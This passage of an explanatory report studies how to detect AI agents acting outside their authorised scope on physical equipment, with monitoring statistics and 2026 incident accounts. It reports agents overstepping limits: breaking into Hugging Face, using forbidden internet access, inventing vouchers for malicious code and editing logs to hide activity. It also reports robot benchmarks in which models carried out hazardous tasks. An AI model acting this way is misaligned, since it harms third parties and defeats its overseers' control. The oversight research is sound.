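Biological results often arrive late. Even in the cell-free experiments, most plates incubated for about 20 hours before the final measurement, so the failure of the plate with only sugars took most of a day to show. Organisms can take days or weeks to respond. Slow responses also make it harder to identify the cause. The greenhouse test that withheld the AI's output needed 200 one-hour periods, or a little over eight days. If a culture takes three days to respond, 200 three-day periods would take 600 days. A monitor should therefore measure what the equipment does to the organism, such as the heat, light or dose it delivers, instead of waiting for the organism to react.

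Wide normal variation can hide a response even after it has begun. In the first round of the OpenAI experiments, the standard deviation between copies of the same mixture sometimes exceeded 40% of the average. Staff improved the stock solutions and the pipetting, and the typical figure fell to 17%. Each mixture had four copies. The smallest difference between two mixtures that would stand out from chance at the usual 5% level is then roughly:

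1.96 × 17% × √(2/4) ≈ 24%

At a variation of 40%, the difference would have to be about 55%. Such a comparison would miss an unauthorised change that reduced the protein by a tenth. Living cultures and patients often vary more than these mixtures, because they also differ in age, history and health. More copies help, as do control samples that the AI can't manipulate. Better pipetting removed much of the variation in Boston, so it makes sense to check the machines before attributing variation to biology.

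Some biological changes also multiply. If a contaminant in a culture doubles every d hours, N₀ cells become N(t) after t hours:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

Suppose one contaminating cell enters a culture, its population doubles every hour, and the detector can't register fewer than a million cells. The alarm comes after about 20 hours, and an hour later there are two million cells. A detector ten times as sensitive would raise the alarm only 3.3 hours earlier, because 3.3 doublings make a tenfold increase. A warning based on the log of the step that let the contaminant in could come 20 hours before the detector's alarm. Real growth slows as food runs out, but the experiment may already be ruined by then.

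Restoring the old settings may not undo the damage. If an incubator overheats for one night, cooling it in the morning won't revive the dead cells. The surviving cells may also differ from the original population, so the culture can look healthy a week later and still give different results. The laboratory can compare the culture with samples frozen before the AI took control, or start again from those samples, but neither is possible with a patient.

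Finally, measuring an organism can disturb it. Opening an incubator to take a sample lets in cooler air, and the light from a microscope can damage cells. One researcher who uses MHS at Janelia studies how sleep helps the body recover from stress. In a study like that, extra images could disturb the sleep they were meant to record. An AI that may take images whenever it is uncertain can therefore change an experiment using only permitted measurements, so the operator should limit the total light as well as the number of writes. The monitor can also disturb the organism, so readings from the equipment are again safer than extra samples from the organism.

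### Signs in a laboratory

The table lists signs that a laboratory could look for. Several of the innocent explanations come from the pilots and the OpenAI experiments.

| Sign | Where to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reagent use doesn't match the protocol | Weight of the stock bottles, dispenser log | Some liquid stays in the tubing |
| Unplanned steps or samples | Approved plan, count of used plates | The agent repeated a failed run, as its instructions allowed |
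| Altered incubation temperature or time | Incubator log, separate thermometer and clock | The next instrument was busy |
| Repeated attempts on one sample | Harness log, camera | The machine failed to pick up a pipette tip |
| Order outside the study | Purchasing account, deliveries | A scientist approved a reagent that the AI had suggested |

Tracking reagents can help reveal an unplanned experiment, which usually consumes some. In the OpenAI experiments, the dispenser added 5 microlitres of bacterial extract to each of 384 wells, or 1.92 millilitres per plate. Ten plates should use 19.2 millilitres, plus whatever remains in the tubing. If the stock has fallen by about 21 millilitres, someone may have run an eleventh plate.

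This comparison works best after every batch. Suppose the amount left in the tubing varies by 0.2 millilitres per plate (one standard deviation), independently from plate to plate. Over ten plates, the total varies by about 0.6 millilitres, so an extra plate stands out at three standard deviations. Over 62 plates, the number in the fifth round, the total varies by about 1.6 millilitres, and one extra plate is hard to distinguish from ordinary loss. Using less of a second reagent doesn't hide the extra plate, since each stock has its own balance. But an agent could keep the volume normal by diluting a reagent, so some samples also need a concentration check.

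A monitor needs the laboratory's schedule as well as its instrument settings. When the Boston laboratory was busy, plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. An agent that deliberately extended an experiment would produce the same incubator record. The scheduling software could distinguish the two cases by showing whether another job was occupying the next instrument. A change to the incubator's temperature is more suspicious than a delay, because a queue doesn't explain it.

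Some experiments barely show up in stock records. An agent might reuse discarded material or add a step that consumes nothing, such as shaking a plate for longer. Comparing the number of robot arm movements with the approved plan would catch some of these. This check is easier if the laboratory uses fixed scripts, as the final laser program did, than if the agent chooses each movement as it goes.

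### Insulin delivery as an authorised closed loop

Automated insulin delivery is a closed loop in which an algorithm is permitted to act directly on a patient's body. People with type 1 diabetes use it because their bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, typically every five minutes. The algorithm predicts future glucose levels, and a pump increases, reduces or stops the insulin in response. Many of these algorithms use conventional control methods instead of machine learning, but the monitoring problem is the same. In most current systems, patients still have to enter their meals.

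The loop has the delays typical of living systems. Glucose under the skin lags several minutes behind glucose in the blood, and injected insulin keeps working for hours. The pump can stop delivering insulin but can't remove what it has already delivered. If too much is active, the patient needs sugar or an emergency hormone to counter it.

The algorithm therefore has to account for earlier doses. A simplified formula for the insulin still active is:

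I = Σ dᵢ × max(0, 1 − tᵢ/T)

Here dᵢ is the size of an earlier dose, tᵢ is the time since the device delivered it and T is how long insulin is assumed to work. Real devices use curves instead of this straight line. Suppose T is four hours and a fictional patient received 2 units one hour ago and 1 unit two hours ago. The active insulin is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 units. If she needs 3 units in total at her current glucose level, the algorithm should add only 1.

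Her device also has explicit limits. She and her doctor choose settings such as the glucose target within ranges the manufacturer allows, and the pump has a maximum dose. If the sensor signal disappears for too long, the device typically returns to a preset insulin rate. It logs glucose readings, doses and changes to settings. Alarms warn of low glucose, a blocked tube or a lost signal, and some systems also warn when the algorithm has delivered insulin at its highest or lowest permitted rate for hours.

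These bounds make scope unusually clear. A dose at three in the morning that nobody requested is normal, because the patient authorised the algorithm to give it. A dose above the maximum would be out of scope, and so would one the algorithm gave after she switched to manual control. A missing log entry would be another warning. If the log shows that the pump has delivered 42 units since she filled it with 200, about 158 should remain. If only 150 do, there may be a leak, a gauge error or an unrecorded delivery.

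A changed setting is harder to notice. Suppose a hospital lets a language-model assistant read her records to prepare reports, and by mistake its account can also change her settings. If the assistant shortens T from four hours to two, the formula gives 1 unit of active insulin instead of 2, so the algorithm adds 2 units when it should add 1. The dose is below the maximum, the pump works correctly and the log matches the amount left in the reservoir. The only early sign is the new value of T, recorded as a change by the assistant's account. An alarm on that change could come before the next dose, while a low-glucose alarm might follow an hour or more later.

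The low-glucose alarm is essential for her safety, but it doesn't show what triggered it. Exercise, a missed meal or overestimating the carbohydrates in her dinner can also lower her glucose, and sleeping on the sensor can cause a false low reading. Manufacturers have separate duties to report certain malfunctions and injuries, but a patient whose alarm sounds at night has to act before anyone knows whether her dinner, the sensor or the assistant caused it.

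## How soon is out-of-scope action noticed, and how many alarms are false?

A low-glucose alarm helps the patient only if she has time to eat sugar and the sugar has time to work. Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of. Response time is the time people need to notice the warning, decide what to do, and act, plus the time the action takes to work. A warning can prevent the harm only if the lead time is longer than the response time.

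Suppose a greenhouse AI wrongly switches off the heating at two o'clock on a frosty night. The air cools from 16 °C by 4 °C an hour, and the seedlings start to die when it reaches 4 °C at five. A thermometer alarm set to 12 °C goes off at three, two hours before the harm. The grower needs 10 minutes to wake up and read the message, 40 to drive to the nursery and 10 to start the fallback heater. The air then takes another 30 minutes to stop cooling. The total is 90 minutes, so the grower saves the seedlings with half an hour to spare. An alarm set to 8 °C would have given the grower only an hour, and the seedlings would have died. An alarm on the heater controller's log would have gone off at two and given the grower three hours.

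He should plan for his slowest likely response, since an alarm that gives him enough time to act on a weekday may come too late when he is away for the weekend.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

The best evidence on detection times comes from organisations whose AI agents exceeded their scope during tests in 2026. These cases show how people discovered what an agent had done, but because all of them are digital, they don't show how quickly a heater log or a thermometer would reveal a physical action.

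The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the first sign on the morning of 28 July, when data left a test system through an anonymity network. Detection therefore took up to three days. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the project, within a week of the alert, before publishing its report on 4 August.

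AISI had no monitor designed to watch the exercise as it ran. The malicious code failed because the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

Agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the discovery to software that uses a language model to sort security signals, several of which together revealed the intrusion. The disclosure dates this only to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July or later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting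 it, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July. Detection therefore took between a few hours and a few days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI took longer to discover that its own agents were responsible. According to its technical report, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, 11 days after the agents first reached the internet, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI's research systems. The next day, the alert led investigators to credentials that matched those stolen from Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the company. OpenAI informed the public on 21 July.

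Earlier signs had appeared around 26 May, when an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. On 5 July, after agents overloaded a service, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the service offline and made repairs, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

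These signs came about 46, 14 and 6 days before the break-in. Even six days was long enough to stop an evaluation. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise the significance of the agents' messages at the time. An earlier alarm would have made little difference unless someone with the authority to act had understood it.

Once the intrusion was under way, there was much less time to respond. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. At that rate, the agent would have taken about 27 more actions while a person spent ten minutes assessing an alert.

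Anthropic learned of its own incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its past evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, reports that reviewers found six runs among 141,006 in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to systems at three organisations. The earliest dated from April, so it went undetected for roughly three to four months. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure.

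In one of those runs, Claude published a software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. A warning would have helped the computers' owners only if it had arrived within minutes. The model's reasoning text could have provided one, as it described the action as a real attack before concluding that the environment was staged.

Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs ended. If reviewers picked 10% at random, the chance of including at least one of the six affected runs would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. With a 1% sample, it would be 6%. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This cuts the response time almost to zero, but false alarms interrupt legitimate work.

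None of these discoveries began with a monitor that compared an agent's actions with its scope. A later case came closer to an early warning. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. A greenhouse monitor could likewise find a script for changing the heating before it affects the air temperature.

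### The missing physical case

There appears to be no well-documented case of an AI agent moving equipment without authority. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Hindustan Times in November 2026, said of recent loss-of-control events that "so far they're occurring in cyberspace". ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* describes the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, which lists 30 incidents since 2022. The examples named in the article are all digital: deleted files and databases, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls.

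The closest physical evidence comes from authorised tests of AI models by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one scenario, a model got from a compromised outer network to the control network in just over 16 minutes. In another, according to Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, a model found and moved a robot arm within minutes. But human operators approved every action that could have a physical effect, so the movements were within scope. The company chose the test conditions and didn't name the models.

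These tests suggest how little time an operator might have to respond if an agent moved equipment without permission, though they don't measure how often that would happen. AISI responded within an hour, which is fast by human standards, but its response could have taken more than three times as long as the model in Booz Allen's test needed to reach the control network.

The lack of a documented physical case is also weak evidence that none has happened. People soon complain about a deleted database, but a greenhouse that is a degree too warm may produce slightly earlier tomatoes and a higher fuel bill, which no one would report as an incident. Earlier cases, such as the overfilled wells in the Boston protein experiments, came close to the boundary, but the researchers recorded them as design errors.

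### Ten thousand false alarms for one event

If out-of-scope actions are rare, even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one command in a million is out of scope. A monitor checks every command, catches 90% of those that are out of scope (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (its false-alarm rate). In a million commands, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones. The probability that any given alarm is true is:

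P(true | alarm) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of commands that are out of scope, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate. With these numbers, the result is about 0.00009, meaning that about one alarm in 11,000 is true.

A greenhouse that sends a command every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day, but a real event would occur only once every nine and a half years on average. A supplier with 1,000 such greenhouses would get 2,880 false alarms a day. If each took ten minutes to check, the supplier would need 60 full-time staff to check them all. The staff would soon learn that almost every alarm is false, and might dismiss a real one.

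Reviewers sometimes dismiss true alarms. Anthropic found that staff had rejected some warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. If reviewers wrongly dismiss three in ten true alarms, a monitor with 90% sensitivity has an effective sensitivity of 63%.

A detector that is useful where out-of-scope runs are common can be nearly useless where they are rare. Suppose it judges whole runs, again with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate. In AISI's exercise, where 10 of 122 runs went out of scope, it would raise about nine true alarms and one false one. Among Anthropic's 141,006 runs, with six known cases, it would raise about five true alarms and 1,410 false ones. The number of known incidents a detector would have caught is therefore not enough to judge it. OpenAI reports that its automatic review system would have flagged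 many of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face incident, but the system's value in daily use also depends on how often it flags harmless actions.

### Requiring two signals

One way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only when two signals both trigger. If their false alarms are independent, both trigger on the same harmless command with a probability of 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000, which leaves 100 false alarms per million commands. But sensitivity falls, because both signals must detect the event. If their misses are also independent, the probability that both detect it is 90% × 90%, or 81%.

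| Rule | False alarms per million commands | Chance of catching the event | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 10,000 | 90% | 0.009% |
| Two independent signals | 100 | 81% | 0.8% |
| Two signals that often err together | 2,000 | 81% | 0.04% |
| Three independent signals | 1 | 73% | 42% |

The third row uses an assumed 20% chance, instead of 1%, that one signal gives a false alarm when the other does. The correlation between their errors is then only 0.19, but false alarms are 20 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

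Warning signals in a greenhouse will often be wrong at the same time because their errors share causes. On an unusually sunny afternoon, the air gets warmer than the model predicts and the AI sends commands that differ from its usual pattern. The temperature monitor and the command monitor both raise an alarm, although the sun caused both changes. A power cut, a wrong clock or a software update can also set off several monitors at once.

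Two signals can also miss the same event, as the two detectors at the SWaT water plant did. A useful pair therefore combines signals that fail for different reasons, such as the heater controller's own log and the independent thermometer.

Waiting for a second signal also leaves less time to respond. On the frosty night, the log shows the command at two o'clock, but the thermometer doesn't reach its alarm level until three. The grower could have one signal trigger an automatic check, for example of the heater's power use, and have the system wake him only if that check also finds a problem. On the night before a frost, when a missed event would destroy the whole crop, he might prefer to be woken by either signal and accept more false alarms.

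A narrower rule can help more than a second signal. The 1% false-alarm rate is an assumption, and the rate should be much lower for a rule that flags any write command from an AI that is only allowed to advise, or for a canary such as the dummy vent.

### The Indications and Warning framework

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a way to track whether AI systems in general are becoming harder to control, which alarms from one greenhouse can't show. It adapts Indications and Warning, a method US intelligence agencies developed after the Second World War to anticipate threats such as missile launches. An indicator is a sign to look for, and an indication is a documented case of it. The framework has seven indicators and mainly covers language models and the agents built on them.

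The warning levels run from 0 to 5:

- Level 0: normal operation, with no indications in research, testing or production
- Level 1: indications only in research or controlled evaluations
- Level 2: isolated incidents in production, or several research findings that point to the same indicator
- Level 3: consistent patterns across deployments, two or more indicators together in one system, or growing frequency and sophistication
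- Level 4: widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm
- Level 5: failed control mechanisms, ineffective corrections and harm at scale

The boundaries between levels are unclear enough that a reader could defend placing the summer's incidents at any level from 1 to 4. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology placed them at Level 2. Yet it found three indicators in the AISI case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Two together are enough for Level 3. Three together are a sign of Level 4, as is concealment, which AISI also observed when the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The description of Level 4 doesn't make clear whether one sign is enough or all must be present. All the incidents began in evaluations, which points to Level 1, although they affected real systems.

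A physical action that the AI doesn't report is harder to notice. In the earlier greenhouse case, the AI is only permitted to advise, but an installer mistakenly gave it write access to the heater. One night it raises the setpoint from 16 to 20 °C without telling anyone.

| Indicator | What it covers | Would it register the heater command? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covert pursuit of unintended goals behind an appearance of compliance | Only if the reasoning text or later explanations reveal it |
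| Manipulation | Exploiting people or weak oversight, or working with other AI systems to escape controls | No, because the AI acts alone and influences nobody |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission | Perhaps, if the AI leaves the change out of a report it should give |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | No |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeking access, tools or help beyond what the operator allows | Perhaps, if a monitor flags the unusual command or connection |
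| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | Only after someone notices the warmth and asks what it achieves |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradual loss of safe behaviour during use | Not from a single command |

Of the framework's seven indicators, unauthorised resource acquisition comes closest to covering out-of-scope physical action. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list unusual network connections, calls to other software and permission requests as ways to detect such acquisition. But a sensor-linked AI that already has access requests no permission, and the installer may have approved the connection. The framework mentions unauthorised connections to the Internet of Things (networked physical devices with sensors and software) only in a thought experiment. None of the indicators uses a physical measurement.

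The framework could therefore remain at Level 0 while the greenhouse warms. Adding an eighth indicator, a physical change that no authorised cause explains, would close much of this gap. A single warm night would be weak evidence, but the same unexplained change at twenty nurseries with the same AI would deserve attention. Someone would have to collect readings from all twenty to notice the pattern.

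Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Future systems may fail in ways nobody has listed, and they may already be in wide use by Level 4. AI systems may also act too fast for people to contain them after a warning, which is the lead-time problem at the scale of a whole industry.

### What outsiders can see

People outside an AI company can't read its logs, but they may notice traces its agents leave in public. In *Signals in the Noise* (June 2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues examined whether open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, could detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 14 specialists, and identified 12 observable traces, rating each for feasibility and value.

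Two traces score high on both value and detectability: public transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient AI behaviour, and output that does far more than a task requires or applies great skill to a trivial goal. Round-the-clock activity at an inhuman pace scores low in value because it is easy to imitate. Unexpected connections or copies of a system would be valuable to know about, but outsiders can seldom find them unless regulators have access to company data.

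Bollinger and colleagues also recommend watching traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, since an agent that relies on such a model has to contact one of them whenever it reasons. This could reveal an agent running where nobody expected one. It wouldn't help much in the greenhouse, because the AI contacts its provider whether it is writing advice or planning to change the heating, and the heater command travels over the local network. A model that runs entirely on the grower's own computer produces even less outside traffic.

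The paper came out before the July incidents and describes its methods as untested against confirmed cases. Later events offer a partial test. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) reports that outside researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Public traces can evidently reveal large-scale agent activity, although an agent's statement about its origin isn't proof. But the earliest signs of the Hugging Face breach were inside OpenAI's research systems, where no outsider could have seen them.

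Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open-source methods alone can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Outsiders who already measure something may be the most useful for detecting physical action. For example, an electricity company with hourly readings could see that a greenhouse was using more power at night, but it would have to ask the grower whether the AI, the grower or a cold spell was responsible.

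### Warning signs from ecology

Ecologists have looked for signs that a living system is close to collapse. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) describes an effect called critical slowing down. Near some tipping points, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Its measurements then vary more widely, and each reading resembles the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation).

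A simple model shows why the two rise together:

x(t+1) = φx(t) + e(t)

Here x is the distance from the normal state, e is a new random disturbance with variance σ², and φ is the share of the old distance that remains after one step. The autocorrelation between successive readings is φ, and the variance of x is σ²/(1 − φ²). If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance grows almost fourfold, from 1.33σ² to 5.26σ², even though the disturbances are no larger.

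Suppose an AI controls the fertiliser in a nursery's pond and gradually raises it above the agreed amount. At first, half the cloudiness from a storm remains the next day. Months later, 90% remains, and the pond is close to turning permanently green. The slower recovery could warn the grower while the water still looks clear between storms. Ecological warning signs apply best to cases like this, where a living system is pushed gradually towards a tipping point.

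An abrupt action gives no such warning. If the AI raises the heater's setpoint in one step, the air moves to a new temperature without gradually losing stability first, and an ordinary greenhouse may have no tipping point. Scheffer and colleagues recognise that a sudden external shock can cause a transition without the usual signs.

In some feedback loops, the variance still rises but the autocorrelation falls towards −1. In the earlier example of the forecast that changed the heating, each forecast error had the opposite sign to the last. These errors die out more slowly as the energy-saving program's response approaches a full degree for each missing degree. A monitor that raises an alarm only when both variance and autocorrelation rise would miss the approaching instability.

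Estimating these signs takes a lot of data. With 30 daily readings, the standard error of an autocorrelation of 0.5 is about 0.16. If the true value rises to 0.7 the following month, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.2, as large as the rise. Taking readings every minute doesn't solve the problem if the pond takes days to recover, because most of the readings repeat the same information.

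Other changes can produce the same signs. Stormier weather raises the variance, and a sensor that starts averaging its readings raises the autocorrelation. Even a real loss of stability doesn't show that the AI caused it, since a hot summer can also push a pond towards turning green. Slower recovery could prompt the grower to compare the fertiliser tank's weight with the agreed doses. If he had done this every week, he could have found the excess months before recovery slowed.

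## How do safety evaluations test for unintended physical action?

A grower who relies on his pond's slower recovery as a warning sign won't discover that the AI is adding too much fertiliser until months after it starts. Testing the AI before installation might show him how it behaves when it controls equipment. The closest published tests put language models in charge of robots, mainly in simulation.

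### A robot trial that ended early

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether a general language model could control a robot without being trained to. It used RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tasks such as stacking bowls, folding clothes and inserting tubes into a rack. At each turn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received three camera images and the positions of two robot arms, and chose where the grippers should go next. Ordinary software converted this choice into joint movements and rejected targets that were out of range or out of reach, but it didn't guarantee collision-free movement.

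Astra attempted each simulated task 50 times, for a total of 2,100 attempts. It completed 22.48% on average and scored 28.97 out of 100 with partial credit, ahead of all 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 completed 0.88% with the same interface. Astra's lead came mostly from tasks that depend on understanding language or a scene. On tasks that need precision, it succeeded in 4% of attempts, against 16.75% for the second-ranked model. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* adds that Astra held first place only briefly, and that including a few more tasks of the kind it fails might have put another model first.

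These scores provide little information about unintended effects. In one attempt to build a tower, Astra knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. If the arm had knocked over an object not mentioned in the task, the score might not have changed. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) similarly criticises robot benchmarks in general for recording final success in a way that hides unsafe behaviour along the way.

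Zhang and colleagues also began tests on real robots, but stopped before completing the official set of 18 tasks because Astra repeatedly issued physically unreasonable or unsafe commands. Some of the resulting incidents damaged hardware, but nobody was injured. The researchers don't specify which parts broke.

The researchers kept 33 trials from 12 tasks, on three types of robot. Only one trial, with stacked bowls, succeeded completely. They call this a selective sample because it comes from around the safety stop and has one to four trials per task. It therefore can't show how reliable Astra is on real robots. If the trials that damaged hardware are missing, the sample makes Astra look safer than it was. The scores wouldn't show how safe it was anyway, because 28 of the 33 trials scored zero, and an arm that stopped short of a bottle gets the same zero as one that hit the table.

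It is debatable whether the damage counts as an out-of-scope physical action. The researchers had authorised Astra to move the arms, and letting an untested model do that means accepting that it will drop some objects. But they hadn't authorised it to break equipment, and scope covers effects as well as commands. A description of each incident would help to separate ordinary handling errors from effects that nobody had accepted.

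### Harmless requests in a dangerous scene

A robot can also cause damage by doing what its user asked. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, November 2026) introduced ArmedAgent, a benchmark of 36 tasks in which a coding agent writes programs to move a robot arm. Sun and Zhang tested GPT-6 Astra (at three levels of reasoning effort), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra in simulation, all running in OpenAI's Codex harness.

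In nearly half the tasks, the user makes a harmless request without noticing a danger in the scene. For example, the user asks the agent to wipe a power strip, but the cloth is wet. Or the user asks it to turn on a switch that powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. Sun and Zhang call a risk environment-grounded if it satisfies two conditions:

h(I, K) = 0 and h(I, K, O) = 1

I is the instruction, K is the agent's general knowledge, and O is its observation of the scene. The function h is 1 if this information is enough to conclude that the task is unsafe, and 0 otherwise. In a greenhouse, the instruction "open vent 2" seems safe unless the agent can see seedlings under the vent and frost on the glass.

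An episode counts as unsafe if it reaches an unsafe state at any point, even if the agent later cleans up. Unsafe states include injury, property damage and fire hazards.

| Model | Unsafe outcomes | Number of tasks this implies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 71% | 12 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 76% | 13 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 94% | 16 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 17 of 17 |
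| GPT-6.1 Terra | 82% | 14 of 17 |

The rates are imprecise because each of the 17 tasks accounts for about six percentage points. Even if the tasks were a random sample, 12 unsafe outcomes would be consistent with a true rate between 47% and 87%. The researchers wrote each task to contain a hazard, so the rates don't estimate how often an agent would cause harm in ordinary use.

Differences between the models are also uncertain. Astra had unsafe outcomes on four more tasks at high effort than at low effort. If four tasks changed from safe to unsafe and none changed the other way, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight. Across all categories, the rise from 26 of 36 tasks to 33 of 35 is harder to attribute to chance. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of statistical significance among four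 weaknesses of robot benchmarks, so the problem isn't unique to ArmedAgent.

The result on refusals is clearer. No model declined a task or asked for confirmation in any recorded episode, even when the user plainly requested something harmful. Sun and Zhang sort episodes into unsafe outcomes, refusals and failed attempts, so without refusals, every safe episode was a failed attempt. Astra was therefore safer at low effort than at high effort because it failed more often, not because it was more cautious. If a supplier improved Astra's grip without improving its judgement, the number of unsafe outcomes would probably rise.

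In other tasks, an outsider has planted instructions in material the agent reads. If the agent changes the robot's configuration because of them, ArmedAgent counts the change as soon as the agent saves it, before the arm moves.

Sun and Zhang also had Astra control a real arm in five tasks, run once each, and it produced the harmful outcome in all five. Three tasks asked for offensive drawings or writing. In the fourth, the agent rubbed a bare computer memory module with a wet tissue. In the fifth, it spilled water on a module. Sun and Zhang's text describes the instruction for this task as carrying a cup along a path over the module, but in a caption, the user tells the agent to pour the liquid onto the circuit board, which isn't a harmless request. The researchers treat the five trials as evidence that the risk exists outside simulation, and make no claim about its frequency.

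### Refusing in text but not in action

RoboHarm, a similar benchmark, has fewer tasks but many more trials on real equipment. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave language models five tasks. One task, having the robot stab a doll, was plainly harmful. The others, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, sounded mundane but were dangerous.

Six models refused 72% of these requests when they came as text. When the same models controlled a real robot by setting its gripper positions, they refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol refused in none of their 201 trials.

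Most refusals concerned the doll. The models refused in only 8 of 254 trials with a can on a burner or a battery pack in water, and in none of the 120 trials with a screwdriver and a toaster. RoboHarm therefore supports ArmedAgent's finding that models seldom refuse when they have to infer the danger. ArmedAgent found no refusals of explicit requests either, but its tasks, models and software differ too much from RoboHarm's to show why.

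When Sun and colleagues gave the models a list of the objects and asked only for a robot's plan, the models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 cases. When the models had the same list and controlled a simulated robot, they never refused it, so missing information doesn't explain the drop in refusals.

In the real trials, only 12 of the 214 refusals on safety grounds came after the robot had started the task. In 11 of those 12, the clue was already legible in the first image. Sun and colleagues infer that models check for harm at the start and rarely check again. A separate monitor could repeat the check whenever the robot picks up an object or a camera gets a closer view.

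Searching the models' notes for stated dangers would have missed most of the problem. In 174 runs where a model agreed to put the can on the burner, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in its notes. But a model can name the objects in its notes without naming the danger. In a task with two household chemicals that are dangerous together, Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels in 21 of 22 trials and tried to pour the chemicals together in 18 of those 21. A simple program that looked up the labels could have stopped the arm in time.

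These results are limited because each task has only one wording, some groups of trials are small, and a language model labelled the simulated trials. Models may also act more cautiously when a task looks like a test, in which case they would refuse even less often in ordinary use.

### What the developers' own tests measure

If refusals in text don't carry over to robots, good behaviour in software may not either. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI also tested Astra in browsing and professional computer environments for destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions and circumventing controls.

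This evidence comes from digital settings, so it doesn't show what Astra would do if it controlled a heater. It is also consistent with the robot damage in the RoboDojo trials, because a model can stay within its permissions and still misjudge the height of a table.

Anthropic has tested robot control in simulation to measure capability, not safety. It pauses the simulator while the model decides on its next command, so that a slow reply doesn't affect the result. This is a sensible way to find out the best a model can do, but a safety test should keep the simulator running, because a real object, such as a falling pot, keeps moving while the model decides.

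A developer could adapt the software tests to check whether an AI takes physical actions it isn't permitted to take. The developer could place the AI in a simulated greenhouse, permit it only to advise, leave it a working connection to the heater and count the commands it sends. Commands would help the plants in half the runs and harm them in the other half. Comparing the two halves would show whether the AI stays within its permission or only avoids visible damage.

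### Effects outside the task

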